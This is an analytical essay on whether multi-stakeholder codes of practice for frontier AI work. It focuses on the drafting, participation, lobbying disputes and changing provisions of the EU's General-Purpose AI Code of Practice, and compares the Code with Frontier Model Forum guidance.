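# Multi-Stakeholder Codes of Practice for Frontier AI: Whether They Work

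## What a code of practice is and how to judge one

A code of practice is a written set of commitments that organisations agree to follow. It is more specific than a statement of principles, and joining is usually voluntary. Such codes have covered parts of privacy, copyright and online safety for years. Governments now also use them for frontier AI, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

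The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It was developed through a multi-stakeholder process, a negotiation or consultation that includes companies, civil-society groups, academics and often officials. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people took part over nine months. They were largely self-selected, rather than elected or sampled to represent others.

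An open, well-run drafting process can still produce a code that doesn't change how companies build AI. Judging a code therefore means examining what it commits developers to and what they do afterwards.

### Codes and their neighbours

Principles state an aim without specifying what a developer must do to meet it. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, for example, which the White House issued in 2022, is a set of non-binding principles on matters such as safety, discrimination and privacy. If a developer endorses the principle that AI should be safe, two honest observers can disagree indefinitely about whether it has kept its word. A code of practice leaves less room for that disagreement because it specifies actions, such as running a certain kind of test before release, keeping a particular record, or reporting a given type of incident to a designated office.

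A company's own safety policy may be as specific as a code of practice, but the company alone writes it and can change it at any time. In practice the two overlap. The first draft of the GPAI Code, as summarised in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, already required each provider of the most powerful models to write a "Safety and Security Framework" describing how it would manage risk. Signatories therefore promise, in part, to have a policy, and much depends on what each company puts in it.

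A technical standard is a specification from a recognised standards body. In EU product law, the relevant kind is the harmonised standard, which bodies such as CEN and CENELEC (the European committees for standardisation) write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI law, states that codes of practice under that law carry no such presumption. Unlike all of these, a statute is enacted by a legislature and applies to companies that never agreed to it.

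The detail of these instruments varies separately from their legal force, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from vague and weak to detailed and strong. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than binding legislation yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

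### From self-regulation to law

Codes of practice vary in legal force. Under pure self-regulation, companies make promises that no statute enforces. The safety commitments that AI companies made through the Seoul summit process in 2024 are an example. Governments hosted the talks, but breaking a commitment was not itself illegal.

The AI Pact is a little closer to binding law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is a voluntary initiative that invites companies to comply with the key obligations of the EU's AI law. The pledge has no sanctions of its own, though the law it anticipates does.

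Under co-regulation, private parties write detailed rules beneath a law that sets the aims and that an authority can enforce. The GPAI Code is the example in AI. At the far end is law itself, such as the requirement that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content using the AI Office's template. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the Code as voluntary and the template as mandatory. Both were published in the same summer for the same companies.

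Codes can move along this range. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, traces this shift in EU digital policy. Officials in continental Europe long regarded self-regulation as a poor substitute for law. A code of conduct on illegal hate speech followed in 2016, then a code on disinformation in 2018. Critics faulted the disinformation code for its lack of enforcement, and the parties strengthened it in 2022. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, then formally recognized such codes as co-regulatory tools.

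### What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. That chapter has two tiers. The table draws on the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page and its summary of the obligations.

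| | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working threshold | More than 10^23 operations in training, and able to generate language | More than 10^25 operations in training |
| Duties | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of training content | All of these, and also: notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against cyberattack |
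| Main article | 53 | 55, on top of 53 |
| Chapters of the GPAI Code | Transparency, Copyright | Safety and Security, on top of the other two |

An "operation" here is a floating-point operation, one step of computer arithmetic, and the total measures how much computing went into training. The upper threshold is a hundred times the lower one. Providers that release a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

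The upper tier is the Act's nearest equivalent to "frontier AI". In its questions and answers, the European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The models that fit this definition change as the technology advances, but the operation count does not update automatically, so over time it will include models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission is now reviewing the figure.

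Both articles are short, so providers need a code to fill in the details. The first duty in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, is to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The statute doesn't specify which protocols to use, how many tests to run or who should run them, so a provider needs further guidance to know whether it has done enough. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million.

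The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these duties and organised the GPAI Code. The Commission says the office's tasks include enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and drawing up codes of practice with leading developers. Companies have a reason to attend the talks because the same office runs them and later polices the result.

### Why governments use codes, and the usual objection

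EU lawmakers turned to a code for three reasons. AI safety was a young field without settled methods. Few companies had the expertise to manage models of this size, so the firms being regulated held much of the relevant knowledge. And the duties were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, which CSIS says was too little time to complete the ordinary standards procedure.

The worry about standards has proved justified. When CSIS published its analysis in late 2024, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards for the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI by April 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing in mid-2026, give the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date. Lawmakers cited the delay when they postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The GPAI Code also missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, by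 about ten weeks.

The comparison makes the Code look somewhat better than it should. The high-risk standards cover more ground, and companies that follow them get the presumption of conformity, so their wording has greater legal consequences and there is more to disagree about. A code is faster to write partly because it has less legal effect.

The standard objection, which Gardhouse and colleagues set out in some detail, is that the regulated companies write their own rules. The Act gives model providers the leading role in drawing up a code and other groups a supporting one. Towards the end of the drafting, critics complained that several large American providers had used privileged access to shape the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues add that even after a rule exists, providers keep wide latitude in deciding what it means for them. A company that had no hand in the drafting could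 therefore still benefit from a loose text.

Much of this objection also applies to the alternatives. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the European standards committee for AI as drawn largely from industry, with civil-society groups that have a formal right to take part but often lack the money to use it. Replacing the code with a standard would therefore still leave companies involved in the drafting. A legislature could write the technical detail itself, but it would need the same knowledge from the same firms, and it would have to pass an amendment whenever testing methods changed. If companies have shaped a code to suit themselves, the damage will show in what the code requires of them, so the objection is a reason to examine those requirements.

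### Four tests

Four tests help to decide whether a code works:

1. Does the text require more than companies already do?
2. What share of the relevant developers does it cover?
3. Do those developers comply?
4. Does it last?

These behave more like factors in a multiplication than like points on a scorecard. As a rough formula:

*effect = extra effort required × share of developers covered × share of commitments kept × time in force*

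A zero anywhere makes the whole product zero, however high the other numbers are.

Every developer can sign a code and comply with it for years without the code changing anything. Suppose five developers build every frontier model in a country. They negotiate a code that requires each of them to test new models for usefulness in cyberattacks before release and publish a summary of the results. All five sign, annual audits find no breaches for ten years, and nobody weakens the text. But all five were already running these tests and publishing the summaries before the talks began, and they would have continued without the code, so the first factor is zero.

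The code would have done some good if it had kept the fifth company from dropping the tests in year three to release a model sooner, even though it required nothing new at signing. So the right baseline for the first test is what companies would have done without the code, which may be less than what they did when they signed it. Nobody can observe that directly, so the usual stand-in is existing practice, which is a fair one only where practice was stable.

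The baseline is harder to establish when a code sits under a statute. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* lists three functions for such codes: translating legal duties into technical terms, collecting good practice, and letting companies commit to more than the law demands. A code that performs only the first may add nothing to the law and still require much more than companies were doing. Some of the credit for any change then belongs to the statute, because companies would have had to comply with it somehow anyway. The code's own effect is the difference between its version of compliance and the versions companies would have chosen themselves.

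A frontier AI code's coverage is better measured by the share of frontier models under it than by the number of signatories. One large developer's absence can matter more than a dozen small developers' signatures. For example, a code signed by twenty of twenty-five developers doesn't cover the most capable models if the other five train them.

Compliance depends on how precisely the drafters wrote. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of the coming accuracy standard, which sets out metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy for sale. A company can hardly fail such a requirement. High compliance with a vague text is weak evidence of anything, so the third test means little without the first. Reading the documents can't establish compliance either. Prabhakar and colleagues, who score what governments have put on paper, do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance.

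The last test also needs care, because the GPAI Code is provisional by design. Under Article 53, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard is published. If a standard at least as demanding replaced the Code, its substance would have lasted. The Code would fail the test if it were repealed, or if its successor left out its most demanding requirements. Statutory duties can be set back too. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months or more after they had become law.

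The tests also conflict. The code is voluntary, so each demanding clause gives some developers a reason not to join, and drafters who want every developer to sign will feel pressure to ask for less.

### Binding and credible

A commitment is binding if breaking it has legal consequences, and credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it. These properties are different, though people often treat a binding commitment as a reliable one.

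The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*. During that year, a provider that ignored Article 53 was breaking the law, but the AI Office could not yet act on it. Outsiders had some reason to expect compliance because companies knew that enforcement was coming, but the legal duty alone gave them little assurance. An enforcement authority also needs staff and money, because it poses little threat to a developer if it cannot examine the developer's model, whatever its legal powers.

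Some statutes also don't bind in this sense. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. It sets no penalties for private companies, so a company that disregards its guidance mainly risks damage to its reputation.

A voluntary promise can be credible if it is easy to keep, outsiders can check it, and breaking it would be awkward. For example, if a developer promises to publish its safety policy by 1 March, anyone can check its website on 2 March. The same developer may also promise, in the same code and with the same legal force, to guard its model against theft by a foreign intelligence service. That promise gives outsiders much less reason for trust, because the work is expensive and they cannot see whether anyone has done it.

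## Who takes part when participation is open

On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the AI Office published an open call for people and organisations to help draw up the GPAI Code, with applications due by 25 August. An open call spares the organiser from picking the participants, but it doesn't yield a cross-section of the people a code will affect, because only those who hear about it, qualify, have the time and think the effort worthwhile take part.

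### How an open process narrows

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different entry conditions for different groups. Model providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Academics and other independent experts could join as individuals from anywhere if they showed expertise in at least one topic. Campaign groups and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU, show a legitimate interest and prove that they represented a wider group. An ordinary chatbot user therefore could not join the drafting meetings, although the AI Office held a consultation for all interested parties before drafting began.

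Joining was free and the meetings were online, but following the process properly took many working hours, which the AI Office did not pay for. Participants had to read each draft, attend meetings of at least one of the four working groups, and write comments. The second draft was twice as long as the first, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports complaints that the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge needed to follow it were barriers to entry.

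The timetable was hard on anyone without a dedicated policy team. The first draft came out on Thursday 14 November 2024, and the working groups began discussing it the following Monday. The comment period for the second draft ran across Christmas and New Year. Two of the five meetings on that draft, those on governance and copyright, were scheduled after the deadline for written comments, according to the timetable accompanying the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, also reports complaints from participants that the deadline for requesting a speaking slot passed before they had seen the document.

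Differences in dropout rates compound over several rounds. Suppose a process starts with 800 people from civil society and universities and 200 from companies. In each round, 40% of the first group drop out, compared with 5% of the second. After three rounds, about 170 people remain in each group.

The GPAI Code's figures show no such collapse in total participation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs, independent experts who led the drafting, counted written submissions in their opening statement to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

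| Round | Who could respond | Time to respond | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | All interested parties | Closed in September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | Admitted participants and observers | 14 to 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | Admitted participants and observers | 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | Admitted participants and observers | 11 to 30 March 2025 | After the chairs' count |

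The first round, with a figure of 427, was open to a different set of people, so only the 354 and 336 in the later rounds are directly comparable. The fall between them is 5%. If every submission came from a different participant, about a third of the participants commented in writing on each draft. The share of organisations that did so could be much higher, because several colleagues may have sent one joint response. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the number of approved organisations at nearly 400.

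The total can also stay steady while the participants change. It would still be 336 if a hundred small charities gave up and a hundred trade associations started writing in. The chairs' count doesn't include sector totals for each round, which would show whether this happened.

### Who joined the GPAI Code

Industry made up roughly 20% of participants, according to CSIS, including both model providers and companies that build on other firms' models. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the model providers alone at about 4%, or some 40 of the thousand participants. The rest were mostly civil-society organisations and independent experts.

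CSIS divides the civil-society participants into three camps. One wanted strict safety measures against catastrophic risks from frontier models. Consumer and human-rights groups cared more about privacy and fundamental rights in the near term. Rightsholders' organisations focused on making developers disclose their use of copyrighted work. These groups often wanted different things from the text, so the civil-society majority was not a unified one.

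It is harder to establish where participants came from, because the Commission's announcements of the opening session and of the second and third drafts give totals without a breakdown by country. The entry rules favoured European campaign groups, since those based wholly outside the EU could not join. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies in the separate meetings for model providers, nearly half of the reported list.

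An organiser's choices affect these proportions. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which examines public consultations on AI in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with outreach, consultation design and local concerns. In Australia, individuals were the largest group, with 161 responding, compared with 106 firms and 65 non-profits and charities. The AI Office admitted individuals to the GPAI drafting only as experts.

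### Olson's argument

Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. A favourable rule benefits everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to win it. Someone who campaigns alone therefore bears the whole cost and receives only a share of the benefit. Acting alone pays when:

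*member's share × value of the rule to the whole group > cost of campaigning*

A hypothetical copyright clause would cost ten developers €5 million a year each and be worth €20 a year to each of five million writers and artists. Following the talks properly would cost each participant €100,000. The creators have more at stake in total, €100 million a year against €50 million. But a developer that defeated the clause would save fifty times its spending on the talks within a year, while a writer who secured it would have spent €100,000 to gain €20 a year.

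Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by compelling members to contribute or by offering them something outsiders don't get, such as legal advice. A writers' association that already has paying members can send someone to a drafting meeting without first persuading five million people to contribute.

The few companies with most at stake were heavily outnumbered in the GPAI process, largely because online meetings and free registration let an existing charity or an interested professor join at almost no cost. The figures are therefore weaker evidence against Olson than they first appear. Taking part in the European standards bodies, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) also criticises, costs more, and their industry-heavy membership is closer to what he would have expected.

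His argument fits the work that came after registration better. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil-society organisations often relied on one or two people to follow the whole GPAI process. It also obtained lobbying papers in which two competitors, Google and Microsoft, used identical wording to argue that one category of risk should be optional. A handful of firms can coordinate like this more easily than hundreds of charities that had no list of who else was taking part.

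This is weaker support than it looks, because the largest AI companies are rich as well as few, and would field bigger teams even if group size made no difference. Small AI start-ups would be a better test because they have a lot at stake but little money. If they also organised well, wealth alone could not explain it.

### The workshops for model providers

Model providers could attend the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these workshops in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) by saying that providers are the code's main addressees and should be able to discuss its content directly with the people drafting it. The AI Act gives providers a leading role, which supports some difference in treatment. Separate workshops also have a practical advantage, because a company may tell five experts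 how it tests an unreleased model when it wouldn't tell a thousand strangers.

The first workshop with providers took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Other participants had answered the consultation by then, but the providers could also question the drafters and answer their questions before there was a text. More workshops followed in each drafting round. The European Commission did not mention plans for additional workshops with civil society and with companies that build on other firms' models until March 2025, when it announced the third draft in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

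Corporate Europe Observatory published criticisms of this arrangement on 30 April (Euronews, 2025). In the general meetings, participants submitted written questions through an online tool and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat function. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said that when civil society finally got a workshop, officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

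The investigation comes from a campaign group with a declared position, and some of its sources are anonymous. The Commission did not reply to the group's questions before publication. But the Commission's own announcements confirm the main point, that providers had regular private access to the drafters long before anyone planned equivalent meetings for civil society. The accounts of the general meetings differ somewhat. The Commission says participants could give verbal feedback and answer polls, which is consistent with the complaint if participants had to book a slot in advance to speak.

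The drafters held the workshops with providers under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard without saying who said it. The Commission promised all participants high-level minutes, and in December 2024 it was still promising to share them. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them. If that is right, the other participants commented on drafts without knowing which objections the providers had already raised.

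*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opinion piece by Nemitz and Oueslati, alleges that American companies were given one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of drafting. It provides no supporting documents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the piece, but Oueslati also co-wrote their paper, so it does not independently confirm the allegation.

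### A seat, a voice and influence

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the process. At the same time, civil-society groups complained that the companies had drowned them out. Both complaints can be accurate, because Google was counting participants and the civil-society groups were describing access to the drafters.

A participant has a seat if the organiser admits them and sends them the drafts, a voice if the drafters consider what they say, and influence if the final text differs from what it would have been without them. The figure of nearly 1,000 measures seats and the 354 and 336 submissions roughly measure voice, but none of these figures measures influence. The submission counts are an incomplete measure even of voice, because a contractor's staff reportedly summarised some written comments before they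 reached the chairs.

Participants' own accounts don't establish whether they influenced the Code. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that contributed to all four working groups, says in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the final Code reflects most of its recommendations. It may well have persuaded the drafters, but it may also have asked for things that many others wanted or that the chairs already intended to include. Similarly, if the drafters weakened a provision after receiving a company's lobbying paper, that suggests the company influenced them, but they could have had other reasons for the change.

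Companies can also influence a text without commenting on it. Drafters who want a large developer's signature may leave out clauses they expect it to reject, and records of comments would not show this.

For the influence that does leave traces, four records would help:

- every written submission, with the sender's name and sector
- minutes of the provider workshops and a log of one-to-one meetings
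- successive drafts with each change marked
- a table in which the drafters accept or reject each request and give a reason

A researcher could look for clauses on which a provider and a civil-society group asked for opposite changes, and count how often each got the change it wanted. This would measure influence better than overall acceptance rates, because a group that asks only for small corrections will have a high acceptance rate and little influence. The researcher would still need to check whether one side made better arguments.

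*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is partly transparent about its consultation. Its working group received over 60 submissions on a draft, with academia, industry and civil society each contributing at least a quarter. The group then summarized the feedback publicly and explained how the final version took it into account. It withheld names for privacy, so readers can see what changed but not whose comments prompted the changes. Chatham House has called for a public report on the GPAI process that would address, among other things, which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies.

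### Remedies and their costs

Paying participants is the most direct response to the shortage of staff. Giving fifty organisations €40,000 each, enough for perhaps half a person's time over nine months, would have cost the AI Office €2 million. Finding the money would probably have been easier than choosing the fifty and keeping them independent, since an organisation that relies on a regulator to pay its staff may hesitate to criticise it.

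A selected panel can be balanced from the start and small enough for real discussion, but whoever selects the members gains power over the result. The GPAI Code already had such a panel in its thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, whom the AI Office appointed for their expertise and independence. Padova and Thess objected that academics dominated it, so selection had moved the argument about representativeness from the participants to the chairs.

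Quotas that reserve a share of seats for each sector would have done little for the GPAI Code, because seats weren't scarce and participants didn't vote on the text. The drafters' time was scarce, so a rule that the chairs hold one civil-society workshop for every provider workshop, at the same stage of drafting, would have addressed the inequality directly. But it would have added meetings to a nine-month schedule that the unpaid chairs already struggled to keep. Any quota would also require officials to sort participants into sectors, and a professor with industry funding or a non-profit with corporate members is hard to classify.

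Random selection is the only one of these remedies that aims to reach people with no organised interest. An organiser draws names from the population, adjusts the draw to match the population on characteristics such as age and region, and pays people to attend. Some self-selection remains because many of those invited will decline, but the volunteers no longer come only from people who follow AI policy. Participants need time to learn the subject and, in an EU-wide process, interpretation between languages. Such a panel would be poorly placed to decide how a developer should protect model weights from theft. It could reasonably consider whether large-scale illegal discrimination belongs among the risks that every frontier developer must assess, because that question depends on values as well as technical knowledge.

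### Expertise and willingness to be bound

Padova and Thess think that people who look for a representative group misunderstand what a code is for. They call a code "in essence a legal instrument, and not a political vehicle", and warn against giving equal weight to views that lack a technical basis. CCIA's *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024), a study hosted by a technology trade association, similarly recommended before drafting began that providers and other stakeholders participate to different degrees because their roles differ. CSIS argues that a voluntary code written against industry's wishes will have no legitimacy and remain an empty exercise.

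The argument from expertise is persuasive on feasibility, because a company that has run dangerous-capability tests on its own models knows how long they take and where they fail. But it has no special authority on how much risk other people should accept. Other groups also have expertise. Tran and Gueorguieva (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 public comments on 40 potential AI regulations in the United States. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study covers only public submissions, so it would miss unpublished test results that a company shares in a private meeting. That is a reason to hold provider workshops and to publish their minutes.

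Under the AI Act, a code concerns more people than experts and the firms they advise. Article 56, which MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces, says the AI Office must aim for codes that take due account of all interested parties, "including affected persons". Drafters don't need a representative assembly to meet this requirement, but they can't meet it by listening only to the companies that will sign.

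Providers got special access to the GPAI process without having to promise anything in return, so willingness to be bound is not a good reason for that access. They qualified for the workshops by showing that they developed general-purpose models and had operations, or plans for them, in the EU. They could wait until the closing session to say whether they envisaged using the Code. Meta, which was reportedly invited, announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

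## Who writes the text

Different people can draft a code, comment on it and decide when it is finished. Thirteen independent experts drafted the GPAI Code under a regulator's oversight, and hundreds of people commented on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, writes its own guidance. Non-profits have led other efforts, including the Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media and the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions.

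| Text | Who holds the pen | Who comments | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | Providers, civil society, academics, member states | The chairs, after which public authorities assess the result |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | The Forum and its member companies | Mainly member companies | The Forum |
| Synthetic media framework | The Partnership on AI | Companies, media organisations, civil society | The Partnership on AI |
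| Dumfries House Principles | Not clear from public accounts | Participants in confidential talks | Not clear from public accounts |

### Drafting without a vote

The AI Office split the work on the GPAI Code among four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models that pose systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. The AI Office's criteria for choosing the drafters included having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's third draft.

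In each round, the chairs published a draft, read the comments, met participants and revised it. Participants never voted on the text, and no group had a veto. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) told participants that measures could still be added, removed or changed. They also wrote that they were striving for broad agreement on the Code's structure and principles. The chairs could go ahead without that agreement.

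The rule mattered because participants wanted incompatible things. Suppose a rightsholders' association wants developers to name every source of training data and a developer wants to name none. If the text needed everyone's consent, either could block any sentence on the subject. Under the rule, the chairs could choose either position, or one in between, and publish it.

The drafters had limited control over the Code's contents. The AI Act fixed the subjects, so they couldn't drop copyright for being contentious. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the finished Code was adequate. Providers could also decline to sign, which gave them bargaining power even without a vote.

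The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, ran to 36 pages and included boxes of questions for readers, such as what would make an outside evaluator suitable. Oliver and colleagues said they had not had time to write detailed proposals and would settle the details last. They also assumed that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk, and warned that they might need a more complex system of tiers if the number grew. By the third draft, they thought information from the AI Office had confirmed this assumption.

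The second draft was published on 19 December, 21 days after comments on the first closed. After comments on the second closed, the chairs had 55 days before the third was published on 11 March 2025. The final Code missed its May deadline and was published on 10 July, 102 days after comments on the third closed. This was the longest period of rewriting, and outsiders know the least about it because no drafts were made public during it.

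### What changed between the drafts

The chairs originally planned a text in layers, with broad measures at the top and key performance indicators (KPIs) at the bottom to provide evidence that a signatory had met the measures. Oliver and colleagues wanted the indicators to be specific and hard to circumvent. In their sketch, a model with a certain capability would need certain safeguards, and indicators would guide how the provider applied them.

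The third draft had no key performance indicators (KPIs), and the chairs told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. According to the European Commission's text, the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Neither is a good substitute for the other. A KPI can give the AI Office a fixed yardstick, such as the share of attacks a safeguard must block in a standard test, while a report gives it the company's own account of what the company did and why that was enough.

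**The list of systemic risks.** Under the first draft, signatories would have had to treat six things as systemic risks:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over autonomous models
- automated AI research and development
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Illegal discrimination stayed on the compulsory list of risks in the second draft, but in the third the chairs moved it to a list of further risks that providers might consider. The final Code's compulsory list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research remains only as a capability that can contribute to a risk.

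The final text is stricter than the third draft in one respect, because it also requires providers to consider a wider range of possible harms, including harms to fundamental rights, and identify any that are systemic for their model. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, but it can stop there if it concludes that the risk isn't systemic, an option the first draft would not have given it.

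The first draft committed signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It did not define "sufficient", and the chairs asked readers in the same pages when such testing would be appropriate and when it might be counterproductive. By the third draft, a provider needed an outside assessment before release unless it could treat the model as sufficiently safe.

The final Code still requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A provider can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the provider looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

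It is hard to call this simply weaker, because a company that wanted to avoid outside testing could have argued for years about the word "sufficient", whereas the AI Office can ask to see the public call. But the exception for a failed search may be wide. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a provider in a hurry may find none free in time.

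Under the first draft, signatories would have published their Safety and Security Frameworks and their reports on individual models. They could have redacted material that would substantially increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

That last phrase came from the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where it was an exception to their promise of transparency. Oliver and colleagues list those commitments among the sources they reviewed. Under the AI Act, drafters are to take account of international approaches, so the borrowing was legitimate. It also put wording that companies had already accepted into the Code before anyone commented on a draft.

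By the third draft, signatories had to publish information only where it was needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The final Code keeps that condition and limits publication to summaries of the framework and the model reports, with further exemptions for models similar in safety to earlier ones. The AI Office still receives the fuller documents. Independent researchers and journalists lose more access, because the provider is the first to judge whether they need to see anything.

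Other provisions barely changed or became stricter. For reporting serious incidents, the first draft repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay", while the final Code sets deadlines from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. A copyright rule barely changed. It requires signatories to use web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

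### Did American firms weaken it?

Nemitz and Oueslati claim that they did, through privileged access to the drafters. The loss of the KPIs, the shorter list of risks and the conditions on publication fit that claim, but the incident deadlines and the crawler rule don't.

The dates fit the allegation less well, because its most serious part, exclusive access to the latest text, concerns the end of the process, and by 11 March 2025 the KPIs had already gone and discrimination had already become optional. If companies caused those changes, they probably did so through written comments and the provider workshops, whose existence the Commission had announced. The relevant comparison for the final months is between the third draft and the published Code. The number of safety and security commitments fell from sixteen to ten, but this proves little because the drafters merged several of them. The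 wider duty to consider fundamental rights changed in the opposite direction from the one Nemitz and Oueslati describe.

Comparing the final list of risks with the companies' own safety policies also tests the claim. If the companies had dictated the list, the two should look alike. They match on discrimination, which the leading developers' frameworks for catastrophic risk also left out, but differ on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework in April 2025, three months before the final Code put harmful manipulation on the compulsory list. They also differ on automated AI research, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tracked but the drafters took off the compulsory list. That removal could still have suited the companies, which might prefer to track a risk on their own terms than answer to a regulator for it.

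The chairs also had a legal reason to demote discrimination. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination arguably falls outside that definition, because a crude hiring tool can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. But a recital of the same Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks such models can create, so a drafter could have decided either way in good faith, and a lobbyist could have made a reasonable case.

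The drafts therefore support a narrower claim than the opinion piece makes. The Code became less demanding on discrimination and publication, and both changes suited providers. The drafts don't show who caused the changes, or distinguish the influence of American firms from that of European ones, which faced the same duties and had the same reasons to want fewer of them. Comments and minutes from the final 102 days could answer more of these questions than any comparison of wording.

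### When companies write alone

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports that describe good practice on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and what a company's safety framework should contain. Nobody signs these documents, so a member that departs from one has not broken a promise.

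The Forum's 2024 brief on safety frameworks covers much of the same ground as the safety half of the GPAI Code: identifying risks, evaluating models, reducing risks and assigning responsibility for them inside the company. The Forum has concentrated on severe threats to public safety, above all biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. It largely leaves out copyright and discrimination, as well as fixed deadlines, minimum safety levels for every member, and any role for an outside body that could find a company in breach.

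Some of these gaps have an innocent explanation. The Forum exists to work on safety and security, so a paper from it on training data and copyright would be odd, and technical guidance doesn't normally set penalties. But the Forum's members chose that remit. The GPAI chairs had to address copyright and incident reporting, whether or not the providers wanted them to, because Articles 53 and 55 cover those subjects.

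The difference is smaller on how much risk is too much, the question that matters most for a dangerous model. The Forum's guidance leaves each company to set its own thresholds. Under the first GPAI draft, signatories would also have sorted dangerous capabilities into tiers themselves, including one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". They would have estimated when they expected to reach their own warning signs and written down the conditions under which they would stop development. Oliver and colleagues would have required a company to set a limit and show it to the AI Office, but they did not say what the limit should be, and they faced the same lack of settled science as the companies.

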